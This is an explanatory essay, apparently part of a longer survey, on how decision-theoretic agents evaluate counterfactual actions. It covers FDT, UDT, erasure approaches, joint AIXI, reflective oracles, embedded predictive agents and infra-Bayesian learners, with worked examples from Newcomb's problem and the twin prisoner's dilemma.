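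Ordinary counterfactuals depend on such choices too. In *Counterfactual spaces* (Park, Yang and Icard, 2026), the actual and imagined worlds can share everything, nothing or anything in between, and the modeller sets how much by choosing the probability measure. For ordinary events, however, there is at least a method, such as Lewis's, which supposes a small miracle just before the act. Schwarz observes that a supposition about what a decision procedure outputs isn't limited to a particular time and place, and that nobody has a good model of suppositions this general, even when they are possible. Lewis's method doesn't carry over, because a program's output is a fact of arithmetic and there is no moment just before it becomes true.

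Kocurek thinks most agents can avoid counterpossibles, but that an agent certain of its own program may not be able to. He doubts that any one ranking or graph suits every case. One of his two suggestions is that designers might have artificial agents use ordinary machine learning to learn which rankings or graphs bring the most utility in a range of typical situations. This could work for predictors and copies like those in the training cases. But utility depends on the actions the agent takes, so agents that rank the best action first do equally well even if they have very different beliefs about the other actions.

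Kocurek also suggests that people know which counterpossibles are true because they know how to try out different interpretations of their words. An agent could do the same by looking for pairs of a world and an interpretation that make "this program outputs C" true, then checking the payoff in each. He admits that the space of interpretations is vast and that only some of them are reasonable in a given context. In the twin dilemma, a reasonable interpretation could not use "C" to mean defecting, and it would have to specify whether the second machine's program changes along with the first.

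Computability theorists know that a solution to the halting problem would also decide validity because they can write the program that turns one into the other. For an agent, the equivalent would be a method that starts from the code of its world and works out which facts to recalculate when its output changes. When the other machine runs a visible copy of the agent's program, the method could simply replace each call to that program with C. This replacement wouldn't cover Dai's harder case, in which a program depends on the agent's only through mathematics.

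## Can the question be asked without supposing anything impossible?

"If this program had output C" supposes something impossible, because "this program" refers to a particular piece of code, and mathematics determines what that code outputs. "If I had cooperated" doesn't mention the code, so the machine that cooperated could have been running different code, which involves no contradiction. An agent may therefore be able to compare its options by supposing something that could have been true.

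### Whatever function I run

Kocurek thinks most agents can ask the question without supposing anything impossible, because "my decision function" has two readings in FDT. It can name the particular function the agent actually runs, or it can be a description, "whatever function I run". The description applies to different functions in different possible worlds, just as "the winner" would apply to a different runner if someone else had won the race. "My function outputs C" is a mathematical falsehood on the first reading, but on the second it could have been true, because the agent could have run a different function.

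The second reading seems to be enough to support the advice FDT's defenders want. In Newcomb's problem, if whatever function the agent runs had output "one box", a predictor who examined the agent would probably have foreseen this and filled the opaque box. Kocurek adds that most people have no use for the first reading, because they don't know which function describes how they decide. On the second reading, that uncertainty can affect their expected utilities.

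The readings coincide for agents that meet a condition he calls Counterfactual Robustness. Let δ be the function that the agent actually runs and δ̂ be whatever function it runs. The double bar means "on the supposition that". In slightly simplified notation, the condition is:

$$P(\hat\delta = \delta \parallel \hat\delta \text{ outputs } a) = P(\hat\delta = \delta \parallel \delta \text{ outputs } a) = 1$$

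Such an agent is certain that it would still run δ under either supposition. The rest follows from modest assumptions about how suppositions work:

1. Suppose that whatever function the agent runs outputs a. The agent is certain that this function is δ, so δ outputs a.
2. Suppose instead that δ outputs a. The agent is certain that it runs δ, so whatever function it runs outputs a.
3. Each supposition guarantees the other, so the agent gives every outcome the same probability under both.

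Rewording the question doesn't help this agent. "Whatever function I run outputs a" describes something possible, but the agent evaluates it by imagining an impossible world in which δ outputs a. This violates the Strangeness of Impossibility Condition, because there are possible worlds in which the agent runs another function.

Few people meet the condition. Kocurek suggests that someone might meet it after years of therapy or a series of brain scans, and so might a decision theorist who is certain she would follow her favourite theory whatever it recommended. He thinks the condition may be more reasonable for artificial agents that can read their own source code. But reading the code isn't enough, because the condition concerns which code the agent would run if it chose differently. A program can be certain that its code is δ and still believe that, if it had cooperated, its code would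 have been different.

### A robot with different code

The policy-dependent source code proposal builds on this possibility. Imagine a robot that learns that its source code is A. It then chooses action X over action Y. Later it simulates A on the same observations and finds that A outputs X, but it remembers thinking that it could have taken Y. If it assumes that its code would still have been A had it taken Y, it has to imagine a world where A outputs Y, although A provably outputs X.

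The proposal separates the code from the policy, which is a function from everything the robot might observe to its actions. One piece of code can't produce two different policies. A robot whose policy was to take Y after reading "A" would therefore have had different code, say B, and would have read "B" instead. This alternative world is consistent, but it isn't quite the one the robot was considering, because the robot never reads "A" there. Its action depends instead on what its policy assigns to "B".

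On this view, what an agent observes can depend on what it does later. The robot read its code before choosing, but if it were going to choose differently, it would have read different code. This is strange, but the view blocks the spurious proofs in the five-and-ten problem. A proof that A takes the $5 implies nothing about the payoff of taking the $10, because an agent that took the $10 wouldn't be running A.

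But nothing determines B. If the robot had different code, something must have caused its programmers to write it. The differences must go back to a different random event, different starting conditions or different laws of physics. The most probable world of this kind may look very unlike ours.

Suppose a program has faced the two bills hundreds of times and has always taken the $10. To evaluate taking the $5, it considers worlds in which a program with that record takes the $5. Those worlds may be odd in other ways too. Say that in a tenth of them, a prize brings the value of the $5 bill to $100. Taking the $5 is then worth 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 5 = $14.50, which is more than $10, so the program takes it. The program evaluates an action by what could have led to it, as did the machine that expected to take the $10 only after a cosmic-ray strike.

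A defender can reply that keeping the code fixed is even stranger. If a program that maximizes its payoff took the $5, then either taking the $5 would maximize its payoff or the program wouldn't be a maximizer, and the second is easier to imagine. That seems right, but the payoffs in the least strange world available may still be a poor guide to the payoffs in the actual world.

A more cautious version replaces A with a program A′ that differs only in returning Y in this one situation. The bills then keep their face value, but the agent still has to decide who else runs A′. If it supposes that the twin or the predictor's model keeps the old code, it gets CDT's answers, as in the variant of FDT that Yudkowsky and Soares rejected. Supposing a different program removes the contradiction, but the agent then needs to know which program to suppose and where else that program runs.

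### Forgetting part of what one knows

An agent could also leave its code alone and ignore some of what it knows, as Chris Leong proposes in *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* (2019). The agent erases information until what remains is consistent with more than one action, then compares the consistent cases.

Leong contrasts this with CDT, which imagines an agent that is the defecting kind until the moment of choice and then magically cooperates. He regards CDT's method as a shortcut that usually gives the same answer as a consistent story in which the agent had a different past, without the work of figuring out that past. The shortcut fails when someone predicted the choice beforehand.

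When choosing between the two bills, the program discards all information about itself except that it takes the $5 with some probability p and the $10 otherwise. Its expected payoff is 5p + 10(1 − p), or 10 − 5p, which is highest when p is 0. The program therefore takes the $10 without needing to explore.

Leong's main example is the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, with a perfect predictor. If the agent sees the million, the predictor must have foreseen that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind, so there is no consistent case in which the agent takes both boxes. Leong has the agent forget both its choice and that it saw the million, which leaves two kinds of agent to compare. Those who would take one box see the million and receive it, while those who would take both see an empty box and get $1,000, so taking one box is better.

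The predictor has to work out what the second kind of agent would do on seeing the million, even though this agent can never see it. Leong addresses this problem by treating the agent as a program and the sight of the full boxes as an input, since a program can respond to an input that represents a situation it could never be in.

A post that Leong wrote later that year, *Transparent Newcomb’s Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing*, revises the proposal. Three assumptions together rule out taking both boxes, and giving up any one of them makes room for it. The payoffs depend on which one the agent gives up:

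| Assumption given up | Taking one box | Taking both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| The agent really sees the million | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| The million is there only if the predictor expected one-boxing | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| The predictor is never wrong | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |

The top row supports FDT's choice and the other two support CDT's. Leong says people usually give up the first assumption. Roughly, they replace "the agent sees the million" with "the agent sees the million, or the predictor is simulating the agent seeing it". He concludes that this is a matter of social convention, not mathematics. One commenter wrote a short computer program in which taking both boxes is a consistent outcome. Leong replied that even if the program was correct, it still needed an argument that it represented the problem as stated. The commenter agreed that there was no real disagreement,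 since Leong was trying to justify what people already do.

Convention may be enough to settle what a puzzle means, but it is less useful to a machine that faces an actual predictor and must work out what to hold fixed.

Forgetting too much also causes trouble. Suppose that after taking one box the agent can choose between $1,000 and $2,000, and that after taking both it can choose between nothing and $10 million. If the agent has forgotten that it prefers more money to less, it can't tell what either first choice is worth, because it doesn't know what it would choose next. Leong solves this by comparing whole policies that cover all three decisions. The best policy that starts with one box brings $1,002,000, and the best that starts with both brings $10,001,000.

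An earlier post of Leong's, *Logical Counterfactuals & the Cooperation Game* (2018), shows how much depends on what the agent knows. Two players each choose A or B. Both receive 10 if they both choose A, and otherwise neither receives anything. Player 1 is going to choose A. Someone tells Player 2 one of two things:

- Player 1 will choose A.
- Player 2 will make the same choice as Player 1.

Player 2 chooses A after hearing either statement, so both are true, and the physical situation is otherwise the same. But the statements imply different answers about what would have happened if Player 2 had chosen B. Under the first, Player 1 would still have chosen A, while under the second, Player 1 would have chosen B too. The payoff is 0 in both cases, but if the payoff for two Bs were 4, choosing B would be worth 4 under the second statement. Leong concludes that logical counterfactuals are more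 about the agent's state of knowledge than about the physical world.

A twin that has worked out what the shared code does is in a harder position than Player 2, because it knows both what the other machine will do and that the other machine will do the same as it does. If it forgets that their choices match, it gets CDT's comparison and defects. If it forgets what the other machine will do, it gets FDT's comparison and cooperates. It also can't just forget its conclusion about what the code does, because it could derive that again from the code. Erasure makes each imagined case consistent, but it doesn't settle the dispute between CDT and FDT, which now turns into a question of what to forget.

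### Choosing before seeing the card

UDT's rule is less arbitrary because the agent goes back to a state of knowledge it really had before its present observations. Demski and Garrabrant use a card game to show the advantage of this.

Alice receives a random card, either high or low. She may show it to Bob, who then gives a probability p that it is high. Alice loses p² dollars. Bob loses p² dollars if the card is low and (1 − p)² dollars if it is high. This rule rewards Bob for honesty. If he believes the card is high with probability b, his expected loss is (1 − b)p² + b(1 − p)², which is lowest when p = b.

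If Alice gets a low card and shows it, Bob answers 0 and she loses nothing. If she hides it, and Bob expects her to hide every card, he answers 1/2 and she loses 25 cents. Showing it looks better, but Bob is good at reasoning about Alice. If she is someone who shows low cards, he knows that any card she hides is high.

| Alice's policy | Loss with a low card | Loss with a high card | Average loss |
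|---|---|---|---|
| Show low cards | $0 | $1 | 50 cents |
| Never show a card | 25 cents | 25 cents | 25 cents |

Before looking at her card, Alice would want to commit to never showing it. UDT has her follow that policy even when she holds a low card. To do so, she has to consider what would have happened with a high card, but this supposes nothing impossible, since she could have received one.

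Demski and Garrabrant describe this game as equivalent to counterfactual mugging, a problem they trace to a 2009 post by Nesov. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, she asks the agent for, say, $100. If it lands heads, she gives the agent $10,000, but only if she predicts that it would have paid her on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100, or $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After the coin lands tails, paying just costs $100. Alice with a low card is in the same position as the agent after tails. Hiding the card costs her 25 cents, and a policy of hiding low cards would have saved her 75 cents only if the card had been high.

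UDT tells the agent to pay. Anyone who thinks the agent in MacAskill's Bomb case should avoid the bomb will probably think this agent should keep its money. In both cases, UDT's advice depends on possibilities that the agent already knows are not actual.

Going back to an earlier state removes only some of the impossibility. The coin could have landed heads, but the agent still runs a fixed program that determines which policy it picks. To compare policies, it has to suppose it picks one that it won't actually pick. It can do this easily only if it hasn't yet worked out which one it will pick. The agent therefore has to go back to before it did certain calculations and made certain observations.

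In a mathematical version of the mugging, the predictor uses a distant digit of π instead of a coin. If the digit is odd, she asks the agent for $100. If it is even, she pays the agent $10,000, provided she predicts that the agent would have paid if the digit were odd. When she makes the prediction, neither of them has calculated the digit, and each gives it a 50% chance of being even. A policy of paying is again worth $4,950. The agent then calculates the digit and finds that it is odd.

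A coin that landed tails could have landed heads, but a digit that is odd could not have been even. An agent that tries to reason from the false statement will get different results depending on the order in which it draws conclusions. The same thing happens if someone assumes that 1 + 1 = 3:

1. Since 2 = 1 + 1, it follows that 2 = 3.
2. But 1 is also equal to 1 + 1 − 1, which is now 3 − 1, or 2.
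3. Replacing each 1 in "2 = 1 + 1" with 2 gives 2 = 4.

An agent following UDT can avoid this by reasoning from its state before it calculated the digit, when it still gave an even digit a probability of 50%. An even digit was just as impossible then, but the agent didn't know it. That ignorance is enough for making a choice, as long as the earlier state is a sensible one to choose from.

It isn't clear how early that state should be. If the agent goes back only to a point after it learned the digit, it refuses to pay and loses the benefit of the policy. If it goes back much further, it knows too little about how its code determines its actions and how the predictor's method depends on that code. These are largely mathematical questions too, and an agent that has done very little reasoning has no particular reason to be right about them.

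An agent that decides from a very early state of knowledge would also accept absurd offers. Suppose it goes back to a state in which it gave 1 + 1 = 3 a probability of 1%. A reliable predictor says that if 1 + 1 were 3, she would have paid the agent $1,000,000, provided it was the kind of agent that would pay her $100 if 1 + 1 were 2. Since 1 + 1 is 2, she asks for the $100. From the early state, the expected value of paying is 0.01 × $1,000,000 − 0.99 × $100, or $9,901, so the agent pays.

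The moment when the predictor made her prediction is a natural place to stop. But an agent may deal with many predictors who made their predictions at different times, and it would need a way to combine the policies that looked best at each time. Demski and Garrabrant add that UDT needs earlier beliefs that cover every situation, but a realistic agent keeps thinking of possibilities that hadn't occurred to it before. They list combining UDT with uncertainty about mathematics among the major open problems in decision theory.

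### No facts about the other action

A more radical response is counterfactual nonrealism, the view that there is no fact about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. On this view, there are only the actions the agent takes and the observations it makes, and the robot that took X had alternatives only in the sense that it didn't yet know what A would output.

The robot can still deliberate before it acts by looking for material conditionals such as "if I take Y, I get at least 10" and choosing the action with the best guaranteed payoff. Once it has simulated A and knows that it takes X, every conditional about taking Y is trivially true and useless. A nonrealist accepts this, because the robot has already used the conditionals to choose.

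Proof-based UDT works in roughly this way, so this view has the same problems with spurious proofs and the troll under the bridge. Replacing material conditionals with conditional probabilities brings back EDT's problem that probabilities conditional on an action are 0/0, and so undefined, when the action has probability zero.

Nonrealism also makes it hard for one agent to judge another. Suppose a faster agent has worked out that a slow agent will take the $5. For the faster agent, "if the slow agent takes the $10, it gets $10" and "if the slow agent takes the $10, it gets nothing" are both trivially true, so it can't use these conditionals to explain what is obviously wrong with the slow agent's choice.

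Another version of the view also drops the idea of choosing. One commenter on the Cooperation Game post suggests listing the possible worlds and noting which has the best outcome. If Player 2 hears that both players will make the same choice, the list contains one world where both choose A and one where both choose B, and a player who turns out to live in the first is better off. Deciding then means finding out which world one lives in. Another commenter objects that effort spent understanding the world is not spent getting what one wants, and that one would expect a businessman to make more money than a scientist. This isn't a very strong objection, since businesspeople also need to understand the world.

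A bigger problem is that the answer depends on which worlds are on the list. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, if the list includes all four combinations of choices, the first machine does best in the world where it defects and its twin cooperates. If the list includes only the two worlds in which the machines match, it does best when both cooperate. Impossibility alone doesn't justify leaving out the mismatched worlds, because one of the matching worlds is impossible too, and an agent that removed every impossible world would have only one left. Nonrealism removes the impossible facts, but the agent still needs a reason to remove some impossible worlds and keep others.

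Demski and Garrabrant take seriously the idea that agents invent their counterfactuals, and Demski's later theory treats counterfactuals as subjective beliefs. But they don't think this idea alone resolves the mystery. Intelligent agents do something when they make decisions, and people easily take the $10. Even if there are no facts about what would happen if they took the other action, we would still like to know how people do this and how to build a machine that can do it too.

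One could define counterfactuals by their role in deliberation, so that whatever fills that role well counts as a counterfactual. Fernandes argues in *The Branchpoint Proposal and the Role of Counterfactuals* that to justify a method for evaluating counterfactuals, its defenders must show how counterfactuals matter to decisions, not just that they do. They must also show that the method delivers counterfactuals that fit that role. For a program, this might mean using whichever counterfactuals lead the agents that rely on them to do well.

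That standard doesn't require impossible worlds, but it is hard to apply without circularity. To tell whether an agent does well by relying on one method, we have to ask how it would have done with another, which is itself a counterfactual question. *$1000 USD prize*, a forum post offering that sum for work on the circular dependency of counterfactuals, observes that counterfactuals don't seem to exist literally but that we also seem unable to do without them. A designer can partly avoid the circle by building two agents and running both, but an agent facing a single choice can't run that experiment on itself.

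## What if the agent predicts its own actions along with the rest of the world?

An agent that can't experiment on itself can still use a model built from everything it has seen. If the model also predicts the agent's own actions, the agent can treat each action as another observation and estimate what usually accompanies it.

Most work on this idea starts from AIXI, Hutter's ideal learner. AIXI considers every program that could be producing its observations and rewards, and gives shorter programs more weight. After each observation, it shifts weight towards the programs that predicted that observation, then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer can run AIXI, because there are infinitely many programs and no general way to tell which of them will ever produce an output. The programs take AIXI's actions as inputs and describe how the world responds, but they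 don't predict which action AIXI will take. Like Alexei with his video game, AIXI stands outside its world, so it can look up the result of any action, including one it will never take.

### Actions as evidence

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study the most direct way to move AIXI inside. Their agent, joint AIXI, uses a single collection of hypotheses to predict the whole sequence of actions and percepts, where a percept is an observation together with a reward. Let h be the history so far and ξ the agent's overall probability, averaged over its hypotheses. The probability of percept e after action a is

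$$\xi(e \mid h\,a) = \frac{\xi(h\,a\,e)}{\xi(h\,a)}$$

This is EDT's conditional probability. The denominator is never zero, because some hypothesis gives every finite sequence a positive probability.

Suppose two hypotheses have equal weight. Under the first, the agent turns left 90% of the time and the reward is 1. Under the second, it turns left 10% of the time and the reward is 0. Turning left doesn't affect the reward under either hypothesis. AIXI learns only from percepts, so it expects a reward of 0.5 whichever way it considers turning. Joint AIXI also treats its own action as evidence about which world it is in, so it gives more weight to the hypothesis that better predicted the action. If it considers turning left, the weights become 0.9 and 0.1 and it expects a reward of 0.9. If it considers turning right, it expects 0.1.

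Predicting its own actions can interfere with an agent's learning. Imagine a simple world where the agent chooses 0 or 1 and the reward always equals the action. AIXI learns this rule, but Wyeth and Hutter show that joint AIXI does not learn it for some sequences of actions. However long such a sequence runs, there are later steps at which the agent's probability for the correct reward is below 1 by more than some fixed amount.

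Such a sequence must be uncomputable, so none of the agent's hypotheses can account for it exactly. Wyeth and Hutter consider these sequences because joint AIXI's own choices are also harder to compute than anything its hypotheses describe. They therefore consider the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions.

Normalising the agent's beliefs fixes part of the problem. Some hypotheses are programs that stop producing output, so the probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1. For example, the agent might give 0.6 to a reward of 1, 0.2 to a reward of 0, and the remaining 0.2 to no further output. Normalising divides the first two probabilities by 0.8, which gives 0.75 and 0.25. If the agent normalises at every step, its probability for the correct percept approaches 1 in any deterministic world that a program can generate, even if an adversary chooses the actions.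 Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the result extends to worlds with randomness, but the question is open.

Neither result shows how joint AIXI would behave if it chose its own actions. It might never choose actions that prevent it from learning, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether it learns to behave well in reasonable worlds. The positive result covers only percepts that follow actions the agent takes, so it doesn't limit how wrong the agent could be about a bill it never takes.

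Wyeth and Hutter also describe a variant that keeps the same hypotheses but updates their weights only by how well they predicted the percepts, given the actions. This variant would learn that the reward equals the action, because it gives any sequence of percepts at least a fixed fraction of the probability that AIXI does. They remark that it seems to give some weight to both CDT and EDT, but to evaluate them by CDT's standards.

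### Programs that can ask about themselves

Joint AIXI's hypotheses don't include the agent itself. The same difficulty arises when two learners try to predict each other. If each runs the other's program, neither ever finishes. Giving each learner a longer list of strategies doesn't obviously help, because adding the first learner's best strategy to the second's list may change the second's best reply, which may then be missing from the first's list. Game theorists call this the grain of truth problem, because a learner can count on learning the truth only if it gives the truth some probability at the start.

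In 2015 Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced reflective oracles to break the loop. A reflective oracle answers questions such as "Is the probability that this program outputs A greater than 1/2?", even about programs that consult the same oracle. A halting oracle can't do this reliably, because a program could query it about the program's own output and then do the opposite. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) explains how a reflective oracle handles such a program. The program queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting A is greater than 1/2, then outputs B if the answer is yes and A if the answer is no.

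1. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output B. The probability of A would be 0, so the answer would be wrong.
2. If the oracle always answered no, the program would always output A. The probability of A would be 1, so the answer would again be wrong.
3. If the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the program outputs A half the time. The probability of A is then exactly 1/2.

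The oracle must answer yes when the probability is above the threshold in the question and no when it is below. When the two are equal, it may answer at random, so the coin toss is allowed. If a program might never finish, the oracle also divides the missing probability among the possible outputs, much as normalising does for joint AIXI.

A computer still can't fully implement a reflective oracle, but some reflective oracles are limit-computable. This means a program can produce estimates that eventually get as close as one likes to the right values, though without showing how close they are. Wyeth and colleagues use these oracles to build a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the best replies for players who are uncertain which strategies in the class the others are using. Players with such beliefs who know the repeated game they are playing come close to a Nash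 equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing only its own strategy. If they don't know the game, the result requires them to use Thompson sampling, in which a player picks a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acts for a while as if it were true. The strategies that achieve this are also limit-computable.

These players can predict one another without an infinite regress, but they still compare options as CDT does. To check for a Nash equilibrium, one changes a single player's strategy and holds the rest fixed. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium in the one-shot twin dilemma, so consistent predictions alone don't produce cooperation.

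Self-AIXI, an agent that Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, predicts its own actions as well as its environment. It has one list of possible environments and another of policies it might be running. For each available action, it estimates the reward from taking that action now and then behaving as it predicts it will, and it takes the action with the highest estimate. As it observes these choices, it learns to predict that it will keep choosing this way. Once it expects to look one step ahead at its next decision, its current estimates in effect look two steps ahead, and so on. Under certain assumptions, its choices therefore approach those of AIXI, which plans the whole future at once.

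One of those assumptions was that Self-AIXI's own policy appears on its list. Catt and colleagues did not show how to construct such a list, but Wyeth and colleagues do, using reflective oracles. The two lists are still independent, however. When Self-AIXI sees itself cooperate, it learns about its own policy but nothing about its twin's, so it defects, as CDT does.

### Beliefs about whole universes

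*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes an agent whose hypotheses are whole universes. Each universe generates the agent's own actions along with everything it perceives, including the behaviour of other agents. The agent updates its beliefs on both its actions and its percepts. If its initial beliefs give more weight to universes with shorter descriptions, they favour universes in which agents resemble one another. The description of a universe with two copies of one agent is roughly half as long as that of a universe with two different agents of similar complexity, because the agent's program has to appear only once.

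The team considered comparing actions by intervening, as CDT does, or by conditioning, as EDT does. They chose conditioning because it allows agents to cooperate with their copies and because current AI models estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily support interventions. They left out FDT, which they found hard to formalize for agents that make a series of choices.

To avoid dividing by zero, the theory requires every action to have some probability after every history. Including one universe in which everything happens at random guarantees this. The conditional probabilities then exist, but they may not be sensible. If the agent takes the $10 bill only in the random universe, it values the bill at the average of that universe's random rewards, whatever the bill is really worth. The cosmic-ray machine had the same problem, with damaged hardware in place of the random universe.

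With a more reasonable set of universes, the agent can work out that it is facing a copy. In one of the paper's examples, two identical agents play a series of prisoner's dilemmas with the same payoffs as the twin dilemma, and each cares only about the current round. Each agent starts with some probability that the other is an exact copy, and gives the remaining probability to the other's policy having been drawn independently from the same pool as its own.

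Let β be the agent's current probability that it faces a copy, and let r be the chance that a policy from the pool cooperates in this round.

1. If the agent cooperates, a copy cooperates too, and an independent player does so with probability r. Cooperating is worth 2β + 2(1 − β)r.
2. If the agent defects, a copy defects, while an independent player still cooperates with probability r. Defecting is worth 1 + 2(1 − β)r.
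3. The difference is 2β − 1, so the agent cooperates when β is above 1/2.

Suppose β starts at 0.3, half the policies in the pool defect in the first round, and a quarter defect in both of the first two. Both agents defect in the first round. A copy was certain to make the same move, while an independent player had only a 50% chance of doing so, so β rises to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5), or about 0.46. After both defect again, β rises to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.25), or about 0.63. This is above 1/2, so both agents cooperate from the third round on. But if more than about 43% of the pool consists of policies that keep defecting as long as the other player does, β never reaches 1/2 and the agents defect forever. Whether two identical agents cooperate therefore depends on their initial beliefs.

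An agent that doesn't treat its actions as evidence can also end up cooperating, because of a false belief. The paper describes one that gives some probability to the world copying its move and returning the copy as the opponent's move. After enough rounds in which both players' moves match, it cooperates because it thinks this causes the other player to cooperate. In settings where agents also have to learn their rewards, the two kinds of agent can settle into the same behaviour, so an observer couldn't tell from their play alone which was reasoning correctly.

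### The move that nobody makes

Eventually the agents become certain that both will cooperate, so defecting has probability zero and each agent again needs a value for an action it won't take. The paper's one-shot prisoner's dilemma shows how the theory assigns one. Suppose an agent gives probability 1 − ε to both players cooperating and ε to both defecting.

1. The probability that the other player defects, given that the agent defects, is ε/ε = 1. Defecting is therefore worth 1.
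2. The probability that the other player cooperates, given that the agent cooperates, is (1 − ε)/(1 − ε) = 1. Cooperating is therefore worth 2.
3. Let ε shrink to zero. The agent becomes certain that both cooperate, but defecting keeps its value of 1 throughout.

The theory uses this limit as the agent's belief about what would happen if it defected. Mutual cooperation is then stable, since neither player expects to gain by defecting.

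But the agent can approach the same certainty that both will cooperate through a different series of beliefs. Suppose it gives probability 1 − ε to both players cooperating and ε to its defecting against a cooperator, and ε shrinks toward 0. Defecting is now worth 3, so the agent defects. The prediction "both cooperate" is the same in the two cases, so it can't determine which limit is right. The table shows the consequences.

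| If one player departs from the expected outcome, the other | Both expect to cooperate | Both expect to defect |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the same move | Switching gives 1 instead of 2, so cooperation is stable | Switching gives 2 instead of 1, so defection is unstable |
| Keeps to the expected move | Switching gives 3 instead of 2, so cooperation is unstable | Switching gives 0 instead of 1, so defection is stable |

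The paper's embedded equilibrium makes this dependence explicit. It starts with a set of allowed universes and a probability distribution over them, which nature or a designer supplies and all the players know. For example, a designer who trains an agent against itself might allow only universes in which the players are identical. Each player uses the actual probabilities to evaluate any action it has some chance of taking, and the supplied distribution to evaluate actions that have probability zero. The players are in an embedded equilibrium if each one's policy is the best by this standard.

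The counterfactual is therefore an input to the theory. The Google researchers acknowledge that any claim about what would happen if an agent behaved differently rests on assumptions, so they describe the embedded equilibrium as depending on common knowledge instead of calling it objective. They also prove that, in repeated games, agents that keep learning come close to an embedded equilibrium if they start with the same beliefs about universes and those beliefs give some weight to the actual universe. In that case, the agents' shared initial beliefs take the place of the supplied distribution.

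Taking the counterfactual as an input seems reasonable for someone analysing a game between machines whose code she has seen, but it omits the hardest part for an agent trying to learn what its other actions would bring. When agents also have to learn their rewards, any set of deterministic policies, however bad, is stable for some beliefs that the agents' observations never contradict. For example, an agent can take the $5 every day because it is convinced that the $10 brings disaster. Agents with broad enough beliefs have some reason to explore, but according to the paper, that reason is often too weak to overcome a fear of catastrophe.

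### Preparing for the worst

Universal learners aim for a list of hypotheses that includes the truth, but a real agent is smaller than its world and may have no such list. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and others began publishing in 2020, lets a hypothesis leave some things unspecified by using a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The agent judges each policy by the distribution under which it does worst, then picks the policy with the best worst case.

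Ordinary Bayesian updating discards whatever an observation rules out. An infra-Bayesian agent keeps the expected payoff of those possibilities as a constant attached to each distribution, because it can affect which distribution is the worst. Suppose a fair coin decides between two branches, and the agent has a plan with these expected payoffs:

| | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution X | 0 | 10 | 5 |
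| Distribution Y | 8 | 4 | 6 |

Before the toss, X is the worst case. If the agent saw tails and forgot about heads, it would compare 10 with 4 and prepare for Y instead. Because it keeps half of each heads payoff, it still compares 5 with 6 and prepares for X. Its reasoning after the observation agrees with the plan it made beforehand, which is also the aim of UDT. When the set contains only one distribution, the constant makes no difference and the rule reduces to ordinary updating.

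Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built a small agent of this kind and tested it on Newcomb's problem in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026). The transparent box holds $1, and the opaque box holds either $10 or nothing. The agent chooses a policy, which is a probability p of taking only the opaque box (one-boxing). A predictor with accuracy α reads the policy and predicts one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α). The agent represents this dependence by allowing its set of distributions to differ between policies. It calculates the expected reward for a range of values of p and chooses the value with the highest.

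This model treats failed predictions as ordinary outcomes with their own payoffs and probabilities. If the predictor is wrong, a one-boxer gets nothing and a two-boxer gets $11. When her accuracy α is 0.9, always taking one box is worth 0.9 × 10 = $9, while always taking both is worth 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × 1 = $2. Both policies are worth $5.50 when α is 0.55. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent took one box when the predictor was more accurate than that and both boxes when she was less accurate.

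Aryal and colleagues conclude that their agent makes the best choice for the correct reason, whereas an EDT agent takes one box without modelling the causes properly. However, they gave their agent the full table of payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and the formula that connects the prediction to the policy. The agent had nothing to learn and no rival possibilities to search for a worst case. The formula plays the same role as the arrow from the agent's output to the prediction in FDT's graph. The agent can score a policy it won't choose because the formula already specifies how the predictor would respond to that policy.

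The worst-case rule mattered more in experiments without a predictor. In one, an agent repeatedly chose between two arms. One paid 1 with probability 0.3 and the other paid 1 with probability 0.7, but the agent didn't know which was which. In risky worlds, but not in safe ones, the agent could also lose 1,000 by choosing the better-paying arm. The infra-Bayesian agent prepared for whichever kind of world was worse, while the Bayesian agents started with a probability that the world was risky. Regret here is the expected reward lost compared with an agent that knew everything about the world.

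| Share of worlds that were risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The worst-case rule protected the agent from a badly mistaken starting belief, but it gained nothing over a Bayesian agent whose belief was right, and in mostly safe worlds its median regret was about a hundred times higher. Aryal and colleagues also ran a test in which the chance of reward was between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second, and an unknown process could reset both chances at every step. Their agent always chose the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4, and would have kept choosing it even if the first arm had given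 more reward for a long time. They compared it with Bayesian agents that were each certain of one extreme case, and acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm.

The same caution can prevent cooperation. Suppose an infra-Bayesian agent in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma is unsure whether the other player copies its move or always defects, and guards against both possibilities. Cooperating yields 0 in the worst case and defecting yields 1, so the agent defects, even if the other player is almost certainly a copy. An embedded Bayesian agent would cooperate once it thought the other player was more likely than not to be a copy. To make the infra-Bayesian agent cooperate, its designer would have to rule out in advance that the other player always defects, or have the agent weigh the two possibilities by their probabilities.

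## What depends on this in the design of artificial agents?

Software is easier to copy, read and predict than a person. Anyone who has an agent's source code can run it on an invented situation and see what it does, so an AI system may face Newcomblike problems much more often than people do. Soares and Fallenstein argue that designers need to know what "the best available action" means before they build systems that are supposed to find it.

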